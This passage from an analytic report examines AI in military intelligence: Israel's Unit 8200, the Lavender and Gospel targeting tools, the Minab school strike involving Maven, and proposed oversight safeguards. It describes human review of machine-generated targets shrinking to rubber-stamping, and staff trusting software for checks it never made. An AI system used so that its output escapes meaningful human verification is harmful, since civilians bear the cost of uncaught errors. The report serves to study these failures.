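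How far to trust the unchecked report depends on how rare launchers are. In an invented example, software examines 1,000 sites, 20 of which have a launcher. It finds 18 of the 20 but also wrongly marks 5% of the other 980 sites, producing 49 false alarms. The software has classified about 95% of the sites correctly, but only 18 of its 67 alerts (27%) are right. An analyst who looked at the 67 pictures might remove most of the false alarms in a morning, but without that check the commander receives all 67 alerts.

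The border would warn the commander that nobody had checked the alerts. It would not show the 27% chance that an alert was correct, because it identifies who made a product, not how often such products are right. On the American scale of likelihood, such an alert would be "unlikely" to be correct, but the software would need an estimate of how common launchers are to use that word properly. The border can also be lost when a staff officer copies a detection into a briefing slide or someone enters it in a database, and the next reader may then take it for an analyst's finding.

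Software may also start to decide who receives a product. Palantir's documentation for MSS describes a function called Machine-Assisted Disclosure, which tracks the rules on sharing intelligence with foreign partners and automatically sends them whatever is releasable. This only speeds up delivery if an analyst wrote the product, but if software made it, an allied commander could receive something that no American had read.

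If Damchik is right that automated analysis doesn't exist, the software can only detect, and a commander who receives its output without an analyst's input has to do the analysis himself. He might learn that three vehicles were in the barracks yard at ten in the morning, but he would have to work out whether they were bringing soldiers or beds for a clinic.

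## Israeli military intelligence before and after October 2023

American agencies have published little about their analysts' serious mistakes, but the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have had to publish more. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel in which gunmen killed more than 1,200 people and kidnapped 251. Israeli intelligence did not warn of the attack in time, although it had held a copy of the plan for well over a year.

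Some former officers partly blame automation in Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence unit, for the failure to foresee Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. Other critics accuse the IDF of letting software choose bombing targets in the war that followed. The two accusations involve the same unit and some of the same people, but the evidence for each is quite different.

### Engineers in place of Arabic specialists

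The fullest account of the unit before the attack is Dwoskin's (2024) *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald. It draws on documents and on interviews with more than a dozen people, many of them unnamed.

Brigadier General Yossi Sariel took command of Unit 8200 in February 2021. In a book he published under a pen name, he concluded that within five years technology could replace 80% of the intelligence analysts who specialise in foreign languages. Three people told Dwoskin that the unit then cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders who seemed resistant to AI, and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. One person said 60% of the staff had engineering and technical jobs by October 2023, twice as many as a decade earlier. Sariel declined to comment.

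The software had trouble with Arabic. Hamas operatives often said "batikh" (watermelon) to mean a bomb, and the system could not tell these conversations from ones about fruit. According to two of Dwoskin's sources, an internal audit found that one language tool was less accurate than a human officer would have been.

Official findings support part of this account. The IDF's inquiry into its intelligence found a decline in "deep familiarity" with the enemy's culture, religion, language and history, according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025). In July 2026 Roni Numa, the reserve general who heads a later inquiry, said publicly that he had been shocked that "very serious people" in the units thought a speech-to-text system could replace Arabists who understood the culture and could interpret what they heard, Israel National News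 reported. Numa's remarks confirm the attitude, but he did not say that a faulty transcript had hidden a warning. The details of who left the unit, and why, still depend on unnamed sources.

If those sources are right, Unit 8200 could have lost skill because skilled people left, even if none of its analysts got worse at the job. A before-and-after test like the ones on doctors would miss this loss because it measures only the people who stay.

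### A warning that stopped at the Gaza Division

In the spring of 2022, the IDF obtained a detailed version of Hamas's invasion plan, which it called "Jericho Wall". A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, known publicly as V., took it seriously. According to The Jerusalem Post, she had followed Hamas drills and heard fighters talk about killing everyone in certain Israeli villages. She warned her superiors more than once, the last time in September 2023.

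The Gaza Division's intelligence officer, a lieutenant colonel whose name a court order keeps secret, thought a major invasion was a fantasy. He either did not pass her warnings to his superiors or passed them on vaguely and only days before the attack. The IDF formally dismissed him in September 2026, and he is appealing in court, according to The Times of Israel's *Gaza Division intel officer on October 7 formally dismissed from the IDF* (2026).

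Two former senior military leaders told Dwoskin that the emphasis on technology had eroded the unit's "culture of warning", in which even junior analysts could easily brief top commanders. They said the analyst who had uncovered the plan could not get a meeting with the unit's commanders in time.

But The Jerusalem Post gives other reasons why officers discounted V.'s warnings. She was not a commissioned officer, she had done the research on her own initiative, and she worked in Unit 8200, which collects intelligence, while the IDF regarded its Analysis Division as the experts on threats. She had also been warning of an attack since 2022 without giving a date, and none had come. These reasons could apply in an army without AI. V.'s work also shows that Unit 8200 still had at least one person who could interpret the evidence correctly.

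The inquiry found that V. and her colleagues did not connect the 2022 plan with earlier versions when they first saw it, and that a specialist who had followed Hamas for longer might have done so. It therefore recommended keeping non-commissioned officers and civilian experts in their jobs for much longer. Good search software might also have found the earlier versions, but only if someone had thought to look for them.

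### A belief older than Sariel's reforms

The rival explanation is that Israel's leaders had decided that Hamas was deterred and cared more about governing Gaza than about fighting, and that they interpreted whatever the sensors and analysts produced to fit that view.

A committee under the reserve general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 internal IDF inquiries and interviewed about 80 officials. It reported in November 2025 that the surprise of Hamas's October 2023 attack "did not emerge from a vacuum or a lack of information", according to the official summary quoted by JNS. Shin Bet, the domestic security service, had received versions of Hamas's attack plan, known as Jericho Wall, in 2018 and 2022. It never made the plan a reference threat, meaning a scenario that agencies gather intelligence on and prepare for. According to Israel Hayom (2025), Shin Bet therefore failed to connect weak signs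 from the summer of 2023 with the plan. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* reports that most senior officers who discussed the plan thought Hamas was building up its forces and did not expect an imminent attack. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, says he didn't hear of the plan until after the war began.

On the night before the attack, technical collection picked up warning signs. One was that Hamas operatives had activated Israeli SIM cards. Shin Bet agents dismissed this sign because a similar number of cards had been activated at the same time a year earlier, according to Michigan Public (2025). Intelligence officials also found a plausible explanation for each of the other signs.

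The rare feedback that analysts got was also misleading. In April 2023 intelligence officers warned of possible danger, and when nothing happened, their colleagues concluded that the warning had wasted resources. Israel later learned from captured documents and prisoners that Hamas had come close to invading that month.

According to Numa, the IDF failed to understand Hamas's plans for nearly a decade, so the problem began years before Sariel took command. Technology may still have contributed, because Unit 8200 had been experimenting with data science for more than seven years by then. But Israel had made similar mistakes without machine learning. The commission on the October 1973 war also found that Israel had underestimated its enemies and missed warning signs (Center for Israel Education, 2025). For 2023, the IDF also found "overreliance on technological surveillance".

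The fixed belief therefore explains more of the failure than the software does, though the two may have reinforced each other. After an 11-day war in May 2021, commanders thought that AI-assisted bombing had shown Hamas how badly Israel could hurt it. The IDF believed it had destroyed 100 kilometres of Hamas's tunnels, but The Jerusalem Post reports that it had destroyed only 25 of the 500 kilometres. This overconfidence in technical intelligence helped convince leaders that Hamas was deterred.

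Reliance on electronic sources also gave Hamas an opportunity to mislead Israeli intelligence. The IDF had stopped running its own human agents in Gaza in 2012 and left that work to Shin Bet. Hamas left a misleading electronic trail and used old-fashioned methods to discuss its real intentions. Few people knew the exact time of the attack, so even excellent Arabists might have been able to warn only that an invasion was possible.

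Some critics want better technology as well as more experts. Jacob Rimer, a former Israeli security official, claims in Ynet's *October 7 failure*, an opinion piece, that Unit 8200 had stopped intercepting Hamas's tactical radio, which would be a gap in technical collection. Hanan Gefen, a former commander of the unit, told Lappin in *‘There was no focal point on Oct. 7'* that reports arrived separately that night and nobody put them together. Visual analytics software is meant to help combine such reports, although someone still has to review the result and issue a warning.

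According to Ynet, Turgeman's committee judged the inquiries into the IDF's view of Hamas and into coordination among units including 8200 to be only partial or lacking in conclusions. Sariel, who admitted that he had failed, objected that the military had not asked how its mistaken view had spread. Yehoshua reports in *October 7 was not an accident* that Sariel urged fellow commanders to read a 148-page account of Unit 8200's errors. That document could help show whether the loss of specialists changed any particular assessment.

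### Lavender, the Gospel and the people who checked them

After the attack, the IDF wanted far more targets than its analysts had been producing. A program called the Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to bomb, and another, Lavender, rates people. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel had produced 100 a day.

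Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew site Local Call. Its sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. They said Lavender learns the characteristics of known militants and scores almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. Belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing address could raise the score.

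| Claim | Who made it | Official position or later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software ranks people by their likeness to known militants | The head of Unit 8200's AI centre, in a 2023 lecture | An official described the method, and added that people make the decisions |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four unnamed officers, in +972 Magazine | The IDF denied that such a kill list existed |
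| About 10% of its results were wrong | Unnamed officers, from a check of several hundred cases | No official error rate appears to be public |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each target | One unnamed officer | Dwoskin reports three minutes to five hours for targets from both programs |
| For junior militants, officers checked only that the target was male | Unnamed officers, in +972 Magazine | Another unnamed person told Dwoskin that this happened at certain times |
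| The IDF cut the human intelligence needed to confirm a result from two pieces to one | Two unnamed people, in Dwoskin | The IDF says an analyst must examine every target independently |

Dwoskin's investigation gives some support to +972's reporting, but outsiders cannot tell whether they shared any sources. The Guardian's coverage adds less because +972 had shared its accounts with the newspaper, as Fortune (2024) notes.

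The officers said that about two weeks into the war, after the check of several hundred cases, the army gave sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists. The 10% error rate from that check may be too low. According to +972, the check measured whether people were affiliated with Hamas. But Hamas also ran Gaza's government, and Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers. If the checkers counted police as correct results, more than 10% of the people marked were not fighters. One source who worked with Lavender's developers said the developers had labelled civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives" in the training data, an example of the built-in categories that Suchman criticises.

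The error rate would also have changed with the cut-off score. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people score above the usual cut-off and 9,000 of them are militants. A lower cut-off adds another 5,000 people, of whom only 3,000 are militants. Accuracy then falls from 90% to 80%, though people may still quote the figure from the first check. B. said that the list peaked at 37,000 people and that its length depended on where the army set the cut-off. Even at a 10% error rate, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 people wrongly marked as militants.

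Officers could catch very few of these errors by checking that a target was male. B. said it didn't take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's. An officer might notice if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but a brother using the phone would pass the check.

These officers said that the army did not require them to look further, so this was not simply automation bias. One argued that verifying a junior militant wasn't worth an officer's time. B. said he did "dozens" of checks a day. Fifty checks of 20 seconds each take about 17 minutes, so he had time to look more closely unless other duties filled his day. He said he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval", so the procedure came very close to bypassing human judgement even though a person approved each target.

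B. also defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His point about human judgement in the weeks after a massacre is reasonable, but supporting it would require comparing Lavender's errors with those officers made without it, and no figures for the officers' errors seem to be public.

The formal procedure for approving the Gospel's targets was more demanding. Before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to approve it. One soldier told Dwoskin about a weaker step in a campaign against about 50 buildings. To estimate how many civilians remained, analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby mast and divided by the number of people who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25% or less, the display turned green and the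 building could go to a commander for a decision. For example, if 2,000 people had lived there and 400 phones connected, the result would be 20%. But if another 200 people were still there and were children without phones or had flat batteries, the true figure would be 30%, which is over the limit. A district average also can't show whether a particular building is full.

Senior commanders had little chance of noticing such weaknesses. Former officials told Dwoskin that the reports commanders received did not show which findings came from software and which from people. One doubted that even the person who wrote the report knew. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but the commanders' reports had nothing like the "machine-generated" border that NGA puts on its products.

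### The IDF's denial

The IDF rejected +972's account. It said it does not use AI to incriminate people and that its programs are "auxiliary tools". It also said an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate under IDF directives and international law. It told the Washington Post that the tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made a human-led process more accurate. The Jerusalem Post later quoted the IDF's description of a "meticulous process" that involves professional personnel.

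These statements describe what the rules require, while the unnamed officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. Both could be accurate if commanders relaxed the rules or officers ignored them. If the statements are also meant to describe practice, they conflict with the officers' accounts, because an officer who checks only a voice has not independently verified that the speaker is a militant.

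The inquiries published since then have not settled whether the officers' claims are true. The IDF's four main investigations covered its long-term strategy, its intelligence, the night before the attack and the first 72 hours of fighting, so they stopped well before Lavender reportedly received its sweeping approval. To test the claims, investigators would need the approval records from those weeks, showing the time spent on each target, the evidence the officer opened and the number of targets rejected.

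## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people. Investigators have examined the strike in unusual detail. American records still described the building as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful armed force. The case closely resembles the hypothetical one of a barracks that had become a clinic.

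The Pentagon had not published its report by mid-October 2026, so most public knowledge of the causes comes from unnamed officials who talked to CNN and Bloomberg. Bloomberg's two investigations also ran in the Los Angeles Times, as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* in June 2026 and *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* in September 2026. Some of Bloomberg's sources were well placed to know because they worked on the Pentagon's inquiry, but they said there were limits on what they could share. CNN may have talked to some of the same people.

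### A school on the site of a naval base

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base as part of one compound. By 2016 a fence stood between them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In December 2025 dozens of people seemed to be playing in the yard, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of CNN's reporting. The school operated openly, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

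In 2019, an American analyst examining possible targets noticed the changes and wrote a remark about them in a digital tool. The tool had no connection to the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the official target database, so the remark never reached the record that planners would use. Other people reviewed the building several times in the following years, but none updated the record.

Accounts differ on what the analyst reported. Bloomberg's sources describe remarks about changes at the site, while the New York Times reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. A remark about a new wall and gate would only have raised the question of how the building was used, which a remark that it was now a school would have answered.

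The New York Times also reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery. Such imagery would date from about 2019, when the fence, the separate entrance and the painted walls were already there. If so, the officials could have discovered the change by checking the label against the imagery they already had. CNN's sources said the intelligence on the base was more than ten years old, which may refer to the written entry.

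### Choosing targets for the first day

Before the war, analysts hurried to update thousands of Iranian records. They started with the targets they thought American forces would hit first, mostly mobile targets and threats to those forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. Fixed sites like the Minab compound had a lower priority, and the analysts had not finished when the bombing began. This order made sense for protecting American troops but gave little protection to people in a building whose use had changed.

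The targeting system contained warnings that some records were years old and needed rechecking, and a senior officer had to approve any such target before it could go on the list. CNN reported in July that senior commanders approved targets despite these warnings. Cohen recalls in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. Aydogan (2026) adds in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that the warnings were built into the platform staff use to develop targets.

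How much blame this places on the commanders depends partly on how many records carried a warning. If only a few did, the officers ignored a sign that something might be wrong with those particular sites. If most did, the warning could not have singled out the school, and heeding every warning would have removed most of the sites from the list. In that case the commanders knowingly accepted a risk of error across the whole list.

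The Minab entry went into Central Command's Maven Smart System. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on the command's list, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how each fitted the operation's aims. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg also said that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. This seems to conflict with CNN's account, in which warnings existed. But the warnings may have appeared in the target-development platform and not in Maven, or commanders may have seen them while more junior staff didn't. Someone who expected a flag and saw none could reasonably have concluded that the entry was up to date.

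One of two further checks that might have caught the error was a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm. According to Michigan Public (2026), these teams help commanders confirm that targets are military, and they draw up lists of places that forces must not strike, including schools. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No specialist reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory. Officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning.

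The other check was target vetting, an optional step in which officials review any new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to skip this step on the opening day of a campaign. The Los Angeles Times reports that Central Command vetted targets before the operation. Either this building didn't go through the process, or the people who vetted it missed the change.

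### Counting the dead

The missiles struck at about 10:45 a.m., around an hour after American and Israeli forces began their attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Intercept (2026) reported that the research group Bellingcat had identified the weapon as a Tomahawk, which only the United States was using in the war.

The most detailed count comes from the general prosecutor in Minab, who gave a final total of 156 dead in early April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, the unborn child of a pregnant teacher, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Of the pupils killed, 73 were boys, although many reports call the school a girls' school.

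Other Iranian figures are higher. In March the authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). State media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers had died. The news agency Fars also used 168, but for all deaths, as the Iranian newspaper Kayhan's *پنتاگون در ساعات اول حمله میناب از نقش آمریکا آگاه بود* shows.

| Who gave the figure | Total dead | Children |
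|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, March | At least 175 | Not given separately |
| Iranian state media | At least 182 | At least 168 |
| Fars | 168 | About 120 pupils |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils and an unborn child |
| Bloomberg, June | Nearly 200 | About 120 |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The largest disagreement probably arose because someone mistook the total death toll for the number of children killed. If 168 children had died, the prosecutor would have missed 48 of them in a count he made weeks later, which included a bus driver. The authorities may also have revised early totals as families identified the dead. The smaller gap between 120 and 123 could come from children who were not pupils at the school.

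Amnesty International's figures, 156 dead including 120 children, match the prosecutor's so closely that they probably come from the same count and therefore add little independent support. But every source in the table that counts the children separately reports about 120 or more. Bloomberg calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children.

### An inquiry that stayed with Central Command

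Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. American forces normally assess the damage from a strike in three stages, and they completed the first two within a week. In the third, analysts from the Defense Intelligence Agency usually review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, and his sources called the omission unprecedented for such a prominent strike. An American official told him that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

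That investigation began in March under an Air Force general from outside Central Command, who submitted his findings in April. The command then kept the findings because, the official said, it needed to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In mid-October, sources said the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until at least after the congressional elections of 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Provisions in draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force its release.

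One of Cohen's sources said Central Command had restricted the inquiry's interview material to a handful of officers, although commanders were still launching strikes and could have used it. In this case it was unusually clear that a label had been wrong, but most analysts could not study how the error had happened.

United Nations investigators reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They also found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target.

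### Four explanations

Officials in the Pentagon's inquiry described the strike as the result of many small decisions and missed opportunities. One way to compare the explanations is to ask whether the strike would have happened without each factor. The answers are estimates. They also can't be converted into percentages of blame, because any one of several changes might have been enough to prevent the strike.

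Central Command's officers created the coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied. If the data had been correct, the missiles would almost certainly not have hit the school, although attacks on the base next door might still have damaged it. Military experts cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said that a site identified as a school would have been removed from the target list. Better aim would not have helped, because the missiles hit the building the officers had designated.

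Nobody caught the wrong entry, even though the Pentagon had good reason to expect such errors. In the mid-2010s some of its targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies". MIDB's more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. An armed force with thousands of old entries has to assume that some are wrong and check for errors before it attacks.

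**Disconnected systems.** The strike probably would not have happened if the analyst's 2019 remark had appeared beside the target entry and had clearly identified the building as a school. A remark that mentioned only construction work might have made less difference. Even if the two systems had been linked, people might not have acted on the remark, since later reviewers left the entry unchanged and commanders went ahead despite the warnings that did reach them.

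The missing link still mattered, because the remark could have alerted planners to the changes even if they never looked closely at the images. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally all help approve a target. To use invented figures, if each of four reviewers misses a change of use 30% of the time and they all work from separate evidence, the chance that all four miss it is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If they all rely on the same old entry, the chance could be close to 30%, because a lawyer who reads "naval facility" has as little reason to object as the colleagues who read it earlier.

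More time would have helped only if someone had used it to re-examine the Minab entry, which had been wrong for years despite several peacetime reviews. A few extra days might not have been enough. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff began updating several thousand old targets there, and the critical ones took more than a year. Commanders could have left old, unchecked records off the first day's list, which would have been quicker.

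A civilian-harm review might well have prevented the strike. These reviews include mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, and a reviewer with a recent image could have noticed the playground. Bloomberg reports that it is unclear whether the review would have been enough to raise questions. Staffing limited how much the team could review. At ten minutes per target, one specialist would need about 167 hours to look at 1,000 targets, while ten specialists could finish in about 17. But Central Command had also decided not to involve the team, so keeping all ten people would not in itself have led any of them to review the Minab target.

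Some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence. Without that expectation, they might have checked the entry's date themselves, or they might still have been too rushed to do so. They apparently mistook the absence of an alert for a sign that the entry was current, a kind of automation bias that Kahn and colleagues' experiment with cadets could not measure.

Maven's speed may have contributed to the strike by letting staff prepare more targets than they could check. In March, Defense One (2026) argued that the software lets targeting move faster than people can validate the steps. Bloomberg later reported that Maven reduced hours of work to minutes, which partly supports this. However, that work was preparing target lists, and the report does not establish how much time people spent checking what each building was.

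The strike could easily have happened without Maven. The base was a fixed site that planners would have selected in advance, and it had probably been on an American target list for years. Albergotti's sources said the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and they blamed the people who compile target lists. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because comparing old and new images or searching the internet might have exposed it.

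Later reporting weakens part of that argument. Albergotti wrote in March that American officials had failed to recognise the changes in the images, but Bloomberg's sources have since said that an analyst noticed them in 2019. The distinction between human error and AI error is also less clear if staff relied on software for a check it did not perform, because that would be a human error about the software. It remains plausible that a well-designed automated comparison would have caught the change, but whether such a tool would help in practice also depends on how many unchanged buildings it would flag among thousands of targets.

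### Palantir's reply and the functions it added

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of tools such as Maven often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

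Palantir's reply is compatible with the investigators' reported findings. They did not accuse Maven of malfunctioning, and no public evidence contradicts the company on this point. But software can contribute to an accident while working as designed if its users misunderstand what it does. The sailor in one of Dorton and Harper's interviews made a similar mistake when he took a label for the most dangerous possibility to mean that a threat was present. Whether Palantir shares responsibility for the misunderstanding at Central Command would depend on what its training and screens led users to expect. Some of its employees work at the command's headquarters to keep the software running, but Bloomberg's account does not show that they knew what the staff believed.

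After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions check for anything that would disqualify the target, and for inconsistencies and errors that human reviewers may have missed. The additions do not prove that the earlier version was defective, since it may never have been meant to make these checks.

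The same person said that the functions had already caught some anomalies, but the Los Angeles Times did not report how many, or how many wrong entries the functions miss. Whether they would have caught the error at Minab depends heavily on what they can search. A function that compared the entry with recent satellite images might have found the playground, but one that searched only the official database would not have found the 2019 remark, because the analyst had written it in another system.

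## Proposed safeguards and how far they have been tested

Palantir's added checks run inside the software, but most other proposed safeguards create more work for analysts. Analysts would have to explain how a machine contributed to a judgement, trace its output back to the sources, learn more about how it works, practise without it, or redo a sample of its work. These tasks take time, and hardly anyone has measured whether they improve intelligence.

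### Standards written for human authors

The 2015 text of ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203) does not mention AI, but much of it can be applied to machine output. ODNI requires analysts to state their uncertainty, describe the quality of their sources, data and methods, including how old the information is, and assess plausible alternatives. An analyst who relied on a detector to decide that the old building was still a barracks should therefore give the date of the images, describe the detector's weaknesses and consider whether the building might now be a clinic.

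The directive covers analytic products and assumes that a person writes them. It is less clear how it applies to a database entry or to a picture that software sends out automatically. An analyst can also follow the rules and still mislead the reader, for example by citing three reports without knowing that all three copied the same old entry.

A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that the standards suit long written reports better than the dashboards and maps that decision-makers now use. Polished visuals can suggest more certainty than the intelligence supports. The piece proposes that analysts also record what data they gave a model, what they asked it and why they chose it.

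ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) deals with machine output directly. Its main rules for analysis are:

- Staff remain accountable for analysis that uses AI, and must be able to challenge and reject its findings.
- Agencies must tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent this.
- Agencies must keep data traceable from input to output "to the maximum extent practicable".
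- Agencies must audit their AI periodically and test it for unexpected changes in performance.

The first rule is weaker than it looks, because an analyst accountable for a summary of 500 reports may have had time to read only ten of them. The second would at least make a bypass visible to the commander. Agencies can waive the minimum practices for managing risk. They must report a waiver to the central office within three days of issuing it, so the office may learn of it only when the system is already in use.

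Part of the directive now has an uncertain basis. The directive took its minimum risk practices and its restrictions on AI use from a 2024 presidential memorandum, NSM-25, which President Trump rescinded and replaced in June 2026, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). The rules on accountability, notice and traceability are in ODNI's own text and do not depend on the memorandum. In August, Executive Gov's *Inside ODNI's Push to Modernize IC Technology* reported that ODNI was also working on a new policy blueprint and standards to speed up AI adoption. A separate ODNI standard, which Federal News Network describes, covers how analysts cite public and commercial data, including services that use AI.

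Each agency must regularly review its own products against the standards in Directive 203, and ODNI runs a further review and reports the findings to Congress. These reviews mostly measure how well an analyst sourced, argued and presented a product. Reviewers can judge its accuracy only if they later learn the truth. In *The ODNI Rating Scale*, van Gelder (2019) asked whether the grading method was efficient and how it treated expertise, and noted that the document describing it did not appear to be public. No agency seems to have published a test of whether either directive helps analysts catch machine errors.

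PHIA (2025), the office that sets British standards for intelligence assessment, similarly wants analysts to reference their products fully so that others can audit them.

### Tracing a conclusion and removing a source

A provenance display could show that the three reports copied one entry. Friedman and colleagues built a prototype in 2020 in which a network links each piece of information to the step that produced it and the person or program responsible. The software works out which combinations of sources and steps are enough to support any given conclusion. When the user switches off a source, the conclusion remains supported only if at least one of those combinations is still complete.

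People and programs can also rate their confidence in any item, and the prototype carries those ratings forward to whatever depends on it. In the fictional ship example, a person rates one document at only 0.1, and the low rating carries through the line of reasoning that links the document to the conclusion that the ship was in the United States. When the user removes the document, the other two lines of reasoning still support the conclusion.

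How far the final figure moves depends on a rule the user chooses. Suppose three routes lead to a conclusion, with invented ratings of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

| Rule | All three routes | Without the 0.1 route | Without the 0.9 route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest rating | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Highest rating | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Using the lowest rating makes sense if the conclusion needs every item of evidence. It makes little sense if any one item could support the conclusion alone, because an analyst could then raise the figure from 0.1 to 0.5 by deleting a weak source that did not undermine the conclusion. None of these rules lets agreement between independent sources raise confidence above that of the best one. Friedman and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated statistical methods could do this, but such methods would have to detect copied reports, or repetition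 alone would raise confidence.

For the barracks, switching off the old database entry would remove both the map label and the written summary, showing the analyst that both came from it. The display would probably not show that engineers had also used the database to train the detector, because the prototype treats each program as a single step and does not examine what went into it. ODNI's 2025 directive calls for records of training data and a central register of models, which could help to provide this information.

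A provenance display also can't show evidence that never entered the system, such as the 2019 remark about the Minab building. *SmartBook* has a simpler version that lets readers click from a summary to the claims behind it and the articles they came from. This helps them check what the summary includes but not what it leaves out.

The prototype had not yet been tested with users when the paper came out. A useful test would give two groups of analysts the same reports, including several that came from one source without the analysts being told. Only one group would have the display, and the test would compare how many analysts in each group noticed the shared source.

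### Telling decision-makers how far to trust a model

An analyst who understands a model's weaknesses still has to explain them to a minister. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, commissioned CETaS to study how to do this. Thirty people, including analysts and other officials, took part in interviews and focus groups. In an exercise about election security, sixteen senior officials then received assessments based on the output of an imaginary but technically plausible AI system.

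The officials examined this intelligence much more closely than they normally would other sources. They were more willing to believe that AI had identified an event than that it had found the cause. They would use its output to start an investigation, but would not take high-stakes action without other evidence that they could interpret. A few wanted to know how engineers had trained and tested the model. These more technical participants led the discussion, and others could not join parts of it. One participant, who admitted knowing very little about AI, "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

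CETaS recommends giving information in layers. Everyone would get an assessment in plain language, those who wanted more could ask for technical details, and experts would offer a short briefing before major decisions. Analysts would reduce several measures of the model's performance to its accuracy and its past consistency, then combine these into a single "statistical confidence" rating. That rating would help them choose from the UK government's existing probability phrases and confidence levels.

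A single rating is easy to read but can hide the conditions that affect a system's accuracy. For example, a rating based on Maven's overall accuracy would badly mislead a commander in a snowstorm. Past consistency can also mislead. CETaS cites research in which 91% of machine-learning models got worse over time as new data diverged from their training data.

The exercise explored what made officials feel confident, not whether they decided well. CETaS reports no comparison between groups that received the same warning in different forms, and acknowledges that people may have behaved differently because researchers were watching. Extra detail about a tool could increase trust without good reason, as a reassuring description of the adviser did among the West Point cadets. One person CETaS interviewed also worried that such detail could make readers give the tool too much weight.

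Most participants thought a final report usually needs to say only that AI was used, because the analyst would already have allowed for its limits. This relies heavily on the analyst's judgement. It is also unclear how analysts respond to a model's estimates of its own uncertainty. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory study this question in *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), which considers how to help analysts trust a model as much as its reliability warrants.

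### What analysts need to learn about AI

*All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) argues that analysts need to know enough to question a tool's output, but not how to build or run the tool. The essay distinguishes two kinds of output. AI-facilitated output comes from work analysts could in principle do themselves, such as marking lorries in images. AI-generated output rests on patterns they might never find alone, such as a forecast of an attack based on small changes in thousands of people's movements.

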